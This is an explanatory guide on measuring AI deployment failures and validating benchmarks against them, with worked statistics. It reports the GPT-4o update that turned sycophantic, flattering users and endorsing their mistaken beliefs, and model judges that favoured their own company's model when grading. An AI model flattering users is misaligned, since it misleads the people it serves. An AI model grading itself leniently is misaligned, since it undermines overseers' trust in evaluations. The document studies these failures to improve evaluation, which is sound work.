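# Choosing AI evaluation proxies that predict deployment failures

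## What an evaluation proxy is and what it must predict

An evaluation proxy is a measurement that a developer takes before releasing an AI system to stand in for failures that nobody can observe yet. Developers cannot count the harmful answers a chatbot will give next month, so they count its harmful answers to a set of test prompts and use that count to decide whether to release it. They assume, often without saying so, that a model that does well on the test prompts will also do well with users. Whether this is true for a given test is an empirical question. Researchers have taken most of their vocabulary for discussing this question from psychological testing and some from medicine.

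### A release that went wrong after good test results

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. By 27 April, its staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began a full rollback the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a modest change in the model's behaviour could affect many conversations.

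OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the many checks the update had gone through. OpenAI ran offline evaluations on prepared datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treated the results as "a proxy" for usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a release. These dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. The offline results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

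All of these tests were proxies, but they lacked the right criterion. A criterion is the deployment failure that a proxy should predict, defined so that someone can count it. A usable criterion here might have been the share of replies that endorse a user's mistaken belief because the user holds it. No evaluation in OpenAI's release process tracked anything like this.

The A/B test is the more instructive case because it involved real users. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are also proxies, because people can like a reply that is bad for them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model's answers more agreeable. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings in a trial, whether or not its answers are sound.

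OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" that its models must meet, but it published neither the bar nor the update's score. Such a requirement is a static threshold if it is a fixed pass mark on a fixed test, regardless of the context of use. Some developers have written static thresholds into their policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in its table of company safety frameworks, lists xAI as setting thresholds by scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and the start-up Magic as setting numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks. At Magic, a high score triggers closer testing and further safeguards, or a halt to development. This is more cautious than treating a pass as proof of safety, but a model with a low score still proceeds without the closer testing.

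### Why developers cannot wait for the outcome

Sycophancy became apparent within days, and OpenAI could reverse the release. Many other failures appear too slowly for that. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that fixed pre-release tests of content cannot, even in principle, detect harms that build up over months of interaction, such as emotional dependency on a chatbot and the loss of users' skills. The paper offers no experiment to support this, and a longer trial might pick up early signs. But waiting for the harm itself is hardly practical. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a harm that takes many months to develop may appear only after the version that caused it has been replaced.

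Other failures are too rare to catch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, which replays the openings of past real conversations with a new model and counts its failures. In OpenAI's experiments, the method could not measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Some failures are also too harmful to allow even once, such as a model helping novices build biological weapons. For these, company frameworks base decisions on tests of capability instead of counts of attacks. Medicine similarly uses surrogate endpoints, which are quickly measured outcomes that stand in for the ones that matter to patients.

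### What makes a proxy valid

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) stresses that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it has reached human-expert reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. The paper also distinguishes criteria from constructs. A criterion can be measured directly, such as the number of replies per 100,000 that contain instructions for self-harm. A construct is an abstract concept, such as "safety", that can only be assessed through indicators.

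Five kinds of validity matter for choosing a proxy.

A test has content validity if it includes the cases that matter. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. OpenAI's tests had the same type of gap when they left out sycophancy.

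A test has construct validity if it measures the concept in its name, and only that concept. Researchers use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to test reasoning. But a model can fail an item because it misreads the question or gets the arithmetic wrong, and it can pass one because the answer was in its training data. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of such contamination.

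Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with an accepted outside standard. It is often used to assess graders, the people, programs or language models that label an output as a failure or not. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with teenagers and used a language model to grade the replies. They checked the grader against expert judgement on 30 sampled items, and the labels matched exactly on 77%.

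Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity that measures how well a score obtained now forecasts a failure measured later. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared simulated failure rates for three GPT-5 series models with the rates in actual ChatGPT traffic. Across 60 pairs of failure type and release, some forecast blind and others calculated retrospectively, the simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

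A proxy's incremental validity is how much it improves a forecast over one based on simpler information. A correlation of 0.91 doesn't establish incremental validity by itself. Some failures are persistently common and others persistently rare, so assuming that each failure will keep its old rate could also produce a high correlation. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with that assumption for GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by half or more.

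For a release decision, predictive and incremental validity matter most. A test can cover the right topics and have a sensible name but still predict nothing, or add nothing to what last year's failure rate already predicts.

### Errors in a test's verdicts

Many proxies label each output as a failure or not, and some of these labels are wrong. In the formulas below, TP (true positives) is the number of failures the proxy flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number it misses. TN (true negatives) is the number of sound outputs it doesn't flag, and FP (false positives) is the number it flags by mistake.

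| Quantity | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true failures that the test flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | Share of non-failures that the test leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Prevalence | Share of uses in which the failure occurs | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + TN + FP) |
| Positive predictive value | Probability that a flagged output is a true failure | TP / (TP + FP) |
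| Negative predictive value | Probability that an unflagged output is sound | TN / (TN + FN) |

Predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the quality of the grader:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

As prevalence falls towards zero, the false alarms in the second half of the denominator far outnumber the true failures in the first, and most flags are mistakes even when the grader is accurate. A test set can hide this because it has often been filled with prompts that provoke failures. When the same grader runs on ordinary traffic, each flag is less likely to be a true failure, even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The same arithmetic applies when the test passes or fails a whole model and the failure is a bad release.

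### Three claims a score may support

The least demanding claim is that one model is better than another. The longest record of testing this claim comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for image classification. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) uses it as a case study. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Rankings also held on other image collections where absolute scores fell sharply. ImageNet therefore predicted which model was better reasonably well, even though it predicted error rates on other images poorly.

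A second claim is that a particular failure will become more or less common after release. A ranking can't establish this, because a model can be better overall but worse in one respect. Trial users approved of the GPT-4o update, and their approval may have accurately reflected their preferences, but sycophancy still rose. Someone replacing a deployed model therefore needs to predict whether each important failure will become more or less common. OpenAI scores such predictions by "directional accuracy".

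The most demanding claim is that a failure will occur at a stated rate, say in 10 of every 100,000 replies. Anyone with a fixed limit on tolerable harm needs a claim of this kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which a test score estimates an expected error rate: the test data are independent of the model, the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases of interest, and there are enough of them. Prompts picked for their difficulty violate the second condition.

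Yu and colleagues propose a partial repair, which weights the failure rate on test prompts by how often such requests turn up in real conversations:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that type

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity. The weighted estimates are about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate and toxicity. The failure rate for hate and toxicity is therefore roughly twice that for self-harm on the test, but more than six times as high after weighting. These estimates still assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which can't be checked with the formula.

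Even a good forecast of a failure rate may not show whether the rate has risen or fallen slightly. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its replay method, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. An estimate this accurate can distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but it can't show on its own whether a failure has become 20% more frequent.

### What current benchmarks measure

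Most published safety benchmarks test for failures that their developers already had in mind. Yu and colleagues classified 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) used preset prompts to test for predefined risks, such as toxicity or jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 searched for new variants of known risks, and only 2 could turn up failures that nobody had anticipated. The sycophancy episode suggests that testing can also miss failures that developers have anticipated. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems, but no release test covered it.

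Scoring is coarse too. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), a pass-or-fail proportion is the main or only result. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Fixed data underlie 89% of the benchmarks, and 68% rely on a single exchange with the model, though real conversations are often longer. Yu and colleagues call the result a proxy of a proxy, because benchmarks turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then turn the replies into a number. They coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative, but an error of several points would not change the overall pattern. Counting failures requires a yes-or-no label, but it is a mistake to read the pass rate on hand-picked prompts as a probability of failure in use.

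In a broader review by Bean and colleagues, led from Oxford, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks, including capability tests, from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so for most of the benchmarks, readers cannot tell whether even the ranking of models is more than chance. Although 78.2% defined what they measured, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About half (53.4%) offered evidence of validity, but this could be as little as an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. These figures are imprecise, since second readers of 46 papers agreed only moderately with the first. They also exclude benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so they may not describe the tests used for actual releases.

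Neither set of percentages directly measures predictive validity. *Measuring what Matters* comes closest, with the 31.2% of benchmarks whose authors compared them with a more realistic setting, but such a comparison is not a forecast that someone later checked. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes they are meant to represent, and uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient metric as valid without evidence. Benchmark developers seem aware of the problem. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them, a very small sample, and found a gap between how useful safety benchmarks are intended to be and how they are used in practice to evaluate deployed systems. Two causes came up in the interviews: raters disagree about what counts as unsafe, and it is unclear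 how to make results carry over to other settings.

Part of the gap is deliberate. Williams and colleagues point out that developers choose difficult and adversarial prompts to stress a model in situations that ordinary traffic almost never produces. Such tests do this well, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures occur in deployment, because that requires a sample of real use.

### The order of work

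An evaluator choosing a proxy should first define the failure precisely enough that two people reading the same conversation would agree on whether it occurred. They should then test candidate proxies on models already in use, whose failures they can count, and drop any that don't improve on predictions made from the previous model's failure rate alone. Next, they should draw test cases from real contexts of use and vary those contexts to see whether the failure rate changes. Finally, they should watch people use the system, because a replayed conversation cannot show how a user would have reacted to the new reply.

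Rare failures need separate treatment. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million will probably miss it, which is why OpenAI keeps adversarial testing. The release decision draws on all of this evidence. After release, the evaluator repeats the measurement on live traffic and compares the result with the forecast. A proxy whose forecast was far off should count for less in the next release decision.

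## Defining and counting the deployment failure

"It gives unsafe medical advice" is too vague to count. One reviewer might count only advice that could kill someone, while another might count every reply that fails to recommend a doctor. An evaluator has to choose the definition before looking at the data, because it affects the failure rate, and someone who has already seen the data can pick the definition that gives the rate they want.

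### From a worry to a countable event

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template adapted from how evidence-based medicine frames clinical questions. The evaluator names the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event to count, and the timeframe. In the paper's main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The event counts whether or not anyone comes to harm, so reviewers can identify it from a transcript alone, but the total is not a count of injuries.

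*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tests one form of unsafe medical advice: a confident, definitive answer to a user who has left out information needed for a safe one. A safe reply would point out the gap, qualify the advice or ask a question. This failure can be counted among conversations in which an adult asks what to do about a symptom or medicine but leaves out a fact needed for a safe answer. The count is the number of these conversations per calendar month in which a reply recommends a definite course of action without asking for that fact or warning that the advice depends on it.

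The condition about the missing fact is easy to get wrong. Afrasyab created test prompts by automatically deleting the second half of the user's last message, then audited 33 of them. Fourteen were still answerable, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which caution is the wrong standard. Four language models graded the replies. They were unanimous on 88% of replies to prompts that really lacked necessary information, but on only 56% of replies to rewriting and administrative tasks. This pattern suggests that some apparent grading error comes from a loose definition, though Afrasyab warns against a causal reading.

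A definition can also be too narrow. If an evaluator counts only teenagers who die by suicide with a chatbot's assistance, cases involving adults or attempted suicides become partial matches. Mengesha and colleagues suggest revising a definition when partial matches greatly outnumber full ones.

Severity needs a separate label. Yu and colleagues recommend basing severity scales on earlier research, professional norms or regulation, and stating whether the steps represent equal increases in harm, multiples of harm or a catastrophic threshold. They cite the Abbreviated Injury Scale from trauma medicine as a model. For medical advice, a simple scale could classify each reply by the worst likely result of following it: no lasting harm, harm that needs treatment, or death or permanent injury. The evaluator should report a count for each class, because adding up scores of 1, 2 and 3 would make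 three trivial errors equal to one potentially fatal error.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose that in one week 200,000 people hold 1 million conversations with a chatbot and receive 5 million replies. In 20,000 of those conversations, the user asks a medical question and leaves out an important fact. The chatbot gives 500 unsafe replies, which fall in 400 conversations with 300 users. These invented figures give four different failure rates:

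| Denominator | Calculation | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies (turns) | 500 / 5,000,000 | 10 |
| Conversations | 400 / 1,000,000 | 40 |
| Users in that week | 300 / 200,000 | 150 |
| Conversations with the opportunity for failure | 400 / 20,000 | 2,000 |

All four rates are correct. The rate per user shows how widespread the failure is among users. The last rate is usually the best for comparing models, because it doesn't fall just because people start using the chatbot for more coding and less medicine. But someone must first find the relevant conversations, so its denominator contains errors too.

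OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common risky conversations are, both per user and per message. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. For signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. These rates measure how often ChatGPT had an opportunity to fail, not how often it replied badly.

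Changing the denominator can reverse a trend. In their self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that failing conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Meanwhile, conversations in which failure was possible rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number of failures therefore grew by two thirds while the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

Both totals are probably too high because Mengesha and colleagues took their failure rates from OpenAI's tests on conversations that OpenAI had selected as likely to produce bad replies. This selection affects the trend less, but the trend is still uncertain. A simulation by Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that exposure rose while the failure rate fell, and a 32% probability that the result was too unclear to classify.

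Converting a failure rate per reply into a rate per conversation requires assumptions. If each reply fails independently with probability p, a conversation of k replies contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 replies would then affect about 2% of 20-reply conversations. But failures may not be independent. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so a rate measured on short exchanges may be too low for long ones. OpenAI also notes that signs of risk can be scattered across several messages. A reviewer who sees one message at a time will miss these signs, so such failures have to be counted per conversation.

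For agents, which carry out work with software tools, the usual unit is the task, and the definition of failure must cover repeated attempts. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, reports both the average success rate over three runs and the share of tasks an agent completes on all three. The second figure matters more to someone who needs the agent to work every time.

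The time window should be no longer than the life of a model version. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was in use for only a few days, so an annual average would have hidden most of its effect. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their yearly comparison cannot detect a spike that reverses within the year. Per-user rates also rise with the length of the window because each person has more chances to encounter a failure, so weekly and monthly rates are not comparable.

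### Where outcome data come from

Production logs are the best source for a rate because they contain both the failures and the denominator. But they don't show whether a user followed the advice or what happened next, and outsiders rarely have access to them. Mengesha and colleagues found no public source with a complete count for their self-harm question, and had to generalise from ChatGPT to other chatbots. Even developers can have trouble tracking a rate over time. OpenAI cautions that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because it keeps revising its definitions and tools.

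User complaints are easy to collect and can reveal failures that nobody had defined. But they come only from people who notice a problem and report it. Someone who receives confident but wrong medical advice often can't tell, and users in the GPT-4o trial seemed to like the sycophantic model. A count of complaints also can't be turned into a failure rate without the total number of interactions, which the complaints don't provide.

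Public incident databases collect mostly news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed 9,218. An event gets into such a database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and if the report is then picked up and judged to be in scope. If half of the events reaching each of these six stages passed it, fewer than 2% of all events would appear.

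The self-harm example suggests the real share can be far smaller. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, compared with the estimated millions of failing conversations. Even if the 2025 estimate were a hundred times too high, there would be about 3,300 failures for every entry. Not all of this gap is under-reporting of harm, because many failing conversations presumably led to no injury that a journalist could report.

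Entries are also a poor unit for counting failures. Some of the 12 entries described broad patterns, so the reviewing software estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 failures. The OECD monitor overcounted instead, and its 77 matches for 2025 fell to 3 individual cases once the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

The contents of these databases depend heavily on who submits reports and what the press covers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had reported more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that database and a similar one, AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that reliance on media coverage over-represents large, English-speaking companies. A rising count may therefore reflect a more active submitter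 or greater press interest.

Reporting laws are unlikely to fill the gap soon. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents but does not require authorities to publish them. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events. For now, these databases can provide detailed cases and a rough minimum count of incidents, but not a rate.

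In an expert audit, specialists read a sample of conversations and can catch errors that users and journalists miss. But experts often disagree. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Audits are also small, so a random sample will contain few or no rare failures.

Records of harm, such as court filings, medical records and crash reports, come closest to the outcome people care about. Regulators already collect crash reports for some automated vehicles, but chatbots have no equivalent system. Lawsuits provide some evidence. OpenAI reports that a court has coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding. But court records arrive late, contain allegations that may prove false, and omit people who never sue. It is also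 hard to tell whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot.

An evaluator with access to logs should use them to calculate the failure rate and search the other sources for kinds of failure that the definition leaves out.

### Errors in grading

Developers can't read millions of conversations themselves, so they often use a language model as the grader, or "judge". Afrasyab's study shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Four models replied to 50 shortened conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and the same four models then graded all 200 replies. The table shows the share of replies judged overconfident.

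| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | The three judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second-safest when it graded itself, but fell to third, close to last, when the other companies' models graded it. Part of the difference arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of all four models' replies. Adjusting for this leniency reduced its advantage from grading itself from 16 percentage points to about 11, and with only 50 conversations, the remainder could be chance. Across the four companies, there was some evidence that judges favoured their own company's model (p = 0.04). When Afrasyab used the full panel, dropping any one judge did not change the order of the models. A mixed panel therefore gave a much more stable ranking than a model grading itself.

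The panel was still too lenient by the standards of one clinician. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One accepted 52% and the other 70%, while the four judges accepted between 66% and 84%. Of the 31 replies that all four judges accepted, the stricter clinician accepted 74%. The clinicians agreed on 74% of the 50 replies, so a grader's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on whose labels are treated as correct.

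Researchers often summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives the conventional reading that values above 0.67 are acceptable and values above 0.80 are good. In *PHMForge*, two experts rated 30 industrial scenarios and reached values of 0.74 to 0.82. A Claude Sonnet 4 judge that rated the same scenarios with the same instructions reached only 0.61.

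*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *PHMForge*, cites this as evidence that the judge is a weaker rater than the experts it replaces. The evidence about deployment failures is indirect, because the raters were scoring the realism, difficulty and correctness of test scenarios rather than looking for an agent's mistakes.

A grader can also be reliable on one kind of material and unreliable on another. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real workplace sessions, a model judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human scores on text, but −0.26 on visual work. Each figure comes from only 24 cases. A second model judge agreed closely with the first on visual work (0.87 over 1,428 cases), so comparing the two judges would not have revealed the problem. For each kind of material, an evaluator needs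 human labels or a mechanical check, such as whether an agent deleted a file.

### Correcting the count for an imperfect grader

Agreement statistics can't correct a failure rate. For that, the evaluator needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The grader flags some true failures and, by mistake, some sound replies:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

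Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 replies. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which means a specificity of 99.99%. In 100,000 replies, it catches 9 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags about 10 of the 99,990 sound replies. It therefore reports about 19 per 100,000, almost double the true rate. The formula recovers the right answer:

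(0.00019 + 0.9999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9999 − 1) = 0.00009 / 0.8999 ≈ 0.0001

This only works if the evaluator knows the specificity very precisely. The next table keeps the observed rate at 19 per 100,000 and changes the assumptions.

| Assumed specificity | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 21.1 |
| 99.995% | 90% | 15.6 |
| 99.99% (true value) | 90% (true value) | 10.0 |
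| 99.985% | 90% | 4.4 |
| 99.98% | 90% | −1.1 |
| 99.99% | 80% | 11.3 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity produces an impossible negative rate, whereas a ten-point error in sensitivity changes the estimated rate by only about 1 per 100,000.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a very large sample. If experts label 100,000 replies as sound and the grader wrongly flags 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 5 to 18 per 100,000. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from less than 1 to about 16 per 100,000.

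Having people check every flag is usually better. In a million replies, this grader would raise about 190 flags, few enough for reviewers to read, and 90 of them would be true failures. Dividing those 90 confirmed failures by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100 per million, or 10 per 100,000. This estimate doesn't depend on the grader's specificity, though reviewers' mistakes can still affect it. Sensitivity remains hard to measure on live traffic, because the 10 missed failures are among almost a million unflagged replies. An evaluator can test the grader on a collection of known failures, but the measured sensitivity will be too high if these are easier to recognise than the ones in real use.

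Using the same grader before and after a release doesn't remove the problem. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out in a comparison of two periods. This holds for a grader that misses a constant share of failures, but not for one that adds a constant number of false alarms. If the true rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the grader in the example would report a rise of only 47%, from 19 to 28. The grader's accuracy may also differ between the two models, as may have happened when GPT-5.5 graded itself.

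### A specification to copy

This specification uses the medical example. Anyone adapting it can keep the left-hand column and replace the right.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Definite medical advice despite a missing fact |
| People affected | Adults asking about themselves or someone in their care |
| Opportunity | The user asks what to do about a symptom or medicine and omits a fact needed for a safe answer |
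| Event | At least one reply recommends a course of action without asking for the fact or warning that the advice depends on it |
| Exclusions | Rewriting and administrative requests; questions with a safe answer whatever the missing fact is |
| Denominator | Conversations with the opportunity; report the rate per 100,000 replies as well |
| Time window | One calendar month, with a separate count for each model version |
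| Severity | Worst likely result of following the reply: no lasting harm; harm that needs treatment; death or permanent injury |
| Data source | Random sample of production logs; complaints, incident reports and court records to find failures outside the definition |
| Grader | Model judges from more than one company, excluding the tested model; two clinicians check every flag and a third settles disagreements |
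| Grader accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity against clinicians' labels for each model version, with sample sizes and confidence intervals |
| Result | Number of conversations sampled, flags, confirmed failures in each severity class, and the corrected rate with its confidence interval |

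## Checking whether a benchmark predicts the failure

Once an evaluator has measured how often a failure occurs in several released models, they can check whether a benchmark would have predicted those rates. They shortlist benchmarks whose items cover the intended use, then pair each model's benchmark score with its later failure rate. They hold out the newest model, forecast its failure rate from the older ones, and compare the forecast with a simple baseline.

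### Shortlisting by content

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for inspecting the items themselves. A user describes the intended use in plain language, a language model turns the description into sample questions, and the tool retrieves similar items from more than 20 benchmark suites. Changing the search from "programming in Python" to "programming in Go" sharply reduces the number of matching items. A high score for "programming" is therefore mostly evidence about Python, and a company whose engineers write Go would learn less from it than the name suggests.

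Benchmarks on the same topic can also rank models differently. When Diddee and colleagues compared models on questions about the Hindu religion, some models ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test but almost at the bottom on passage-completion items. An evaluator who finds such a conflict should keep both benchmarks on the shortlist and use the failure data to choose between them.

The tool works better for broad topics than for specific uses. An automated judge rated 89% of the top 20 results as at least partly relevant for topics such as law, but only 56% for applications such as studying for a particular exam. Even relevant results may not test for the failure. If the failure is giving confident medical advice when a relevant fact is missing, a search for medical advice would return many medical questions, but those that state every relevant fact can't test for it. The evaluator has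 to read the items and check whether a model could commit the defined failure on them. Reading the items can rule out a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the remaining benchmarks predict the failure in deployment.

### Pairing scores with later failures

The benchmark scores should come from the version of each model that users received, with the same system prompt and tools, and the failure rates from the period after that version's release. If the benchmark is newer than some of the models, the evaluator can run it on any that are still available. But newer models may have seen the test questions in training, which would make them look safer than they are.

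Suppose a developer has released six models, with A the newest and F the oldest. In these invented figures, rank 1 means the fewest failures.

| Model | Failures on the benchmark | Benchmark rank | Failures per 100,000 conversations in use | Rank in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 3% | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 5% | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| D | 9% | 4 | 40 | 5 |
| E | 12% | 5 | 30 | 4 |
| F | 15% | 6 | 60 | 6 |

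The evaluator holds out A and forecasts its failure rate from the other five models. One simple rule is to divide each older model's failure rate in use by its percentage on the benchmark, take the median of these ratios, and multiply it by A's percentage. The median ratio is 3.3, so the forecast for A is 3.3 × 2, or about 7 failures per 100,000. The baseline assumes that A will fail as often as B, the model it replaces, which gives 10. The true rate is 12, so the baseline is closer. The benchmark also showed an improvement from B to A, although failures in use increased.

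A result from one held-out model is weak evidence, so the evaluator should repeat the exercise for each earlier release, using only the models that came before it.

| Held-out model | Forecast from benchmark | Forecast of no change | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 29 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| B | 10.5 | 15 | 10 |
| A | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The benchmark's prediction is much more accurate than the no-change assumption for C, slightly more accurate for B, worse for A, and slightly worse for D. An evaluator would think the benchmark excellent after testing it only on B, but would discard it after testing it only on A. Over all four releases, it predicted the one large fall in the failure rate but was unreliable about small changes. OpenAI's forecasts of production rates showed a similar pattern, beating the no-change assumption mainly where rates had moved a lot.

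The evaluator should fit the forecasting rule only to models released before the ones it is tested on. If models are held out at random, the rule could be fitted to data from a model's successors, which nobody has at the time of release. The evaluator should also fix the rule before looking at the held-out failure rates, because someone who tries ten rules and keeps the best will usually find one that beats the baseline on four releases by luck.

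### Rank correlation, direction and calibration

Rank correlation measures whether two lists put the models in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the example, the benchmark ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the ranks in use are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. Kendall's τ instead compares the models in pairs. The benchmark puts 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order and 2 in the wrong order, so τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. Without ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order, here 87%.

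These statistics support only the claim that one model is better than another. In the example, both wrongly ordered pairs are consecutive releases, which are the pairs a developer has to decide between.

Directional accuracy is the share of releases for which the forecast correctly predicts whether the failure rate will rise or fall. The benchmark improved with every release, so it predicted five falls in a row. The failure rate fell three times, so directional accuracy was 60%. But someone who ignored the benchmark and always predicted a fall would also have scored 60%. Directional accuracy therefore needs its own baseline, which is the score from always guessing the more common direction.

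For a claim about a stated rate, the evaluator needs calibration, which is agreement between forecast and observed rates. A benchmark can rank every model correctly and still give rates ten times too high. One way to summarise calibration is the typical ratio between forecast and truth, such as "within a factor of 1.5". Another is R², which compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

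R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and below 0 for one that does worse than guessing the average. For the four forecasts above, R² is 0.71 for the benchmark and −0.29 for the no-change baseline. Most of the difference comes from C, where the baseline missed the large fall. Because R² gives large errors extra weight, the evaluator should also report the error for each release. If the forecasts include 80% ranges, roughly 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them.

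### How little six models can establish

A correlation of 0.886 across six models is unlikely to arise by chance, but it leaves the strength of the relationship uncertain. If the benchmark ranked the models at random, 12 of the 720 possible orders would match the failure ranks this well or better, a probability of about 1.7%. The standard approximation, which is rough for so few models, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.99, so the benchmark could be nearly useless or nearly perfect.

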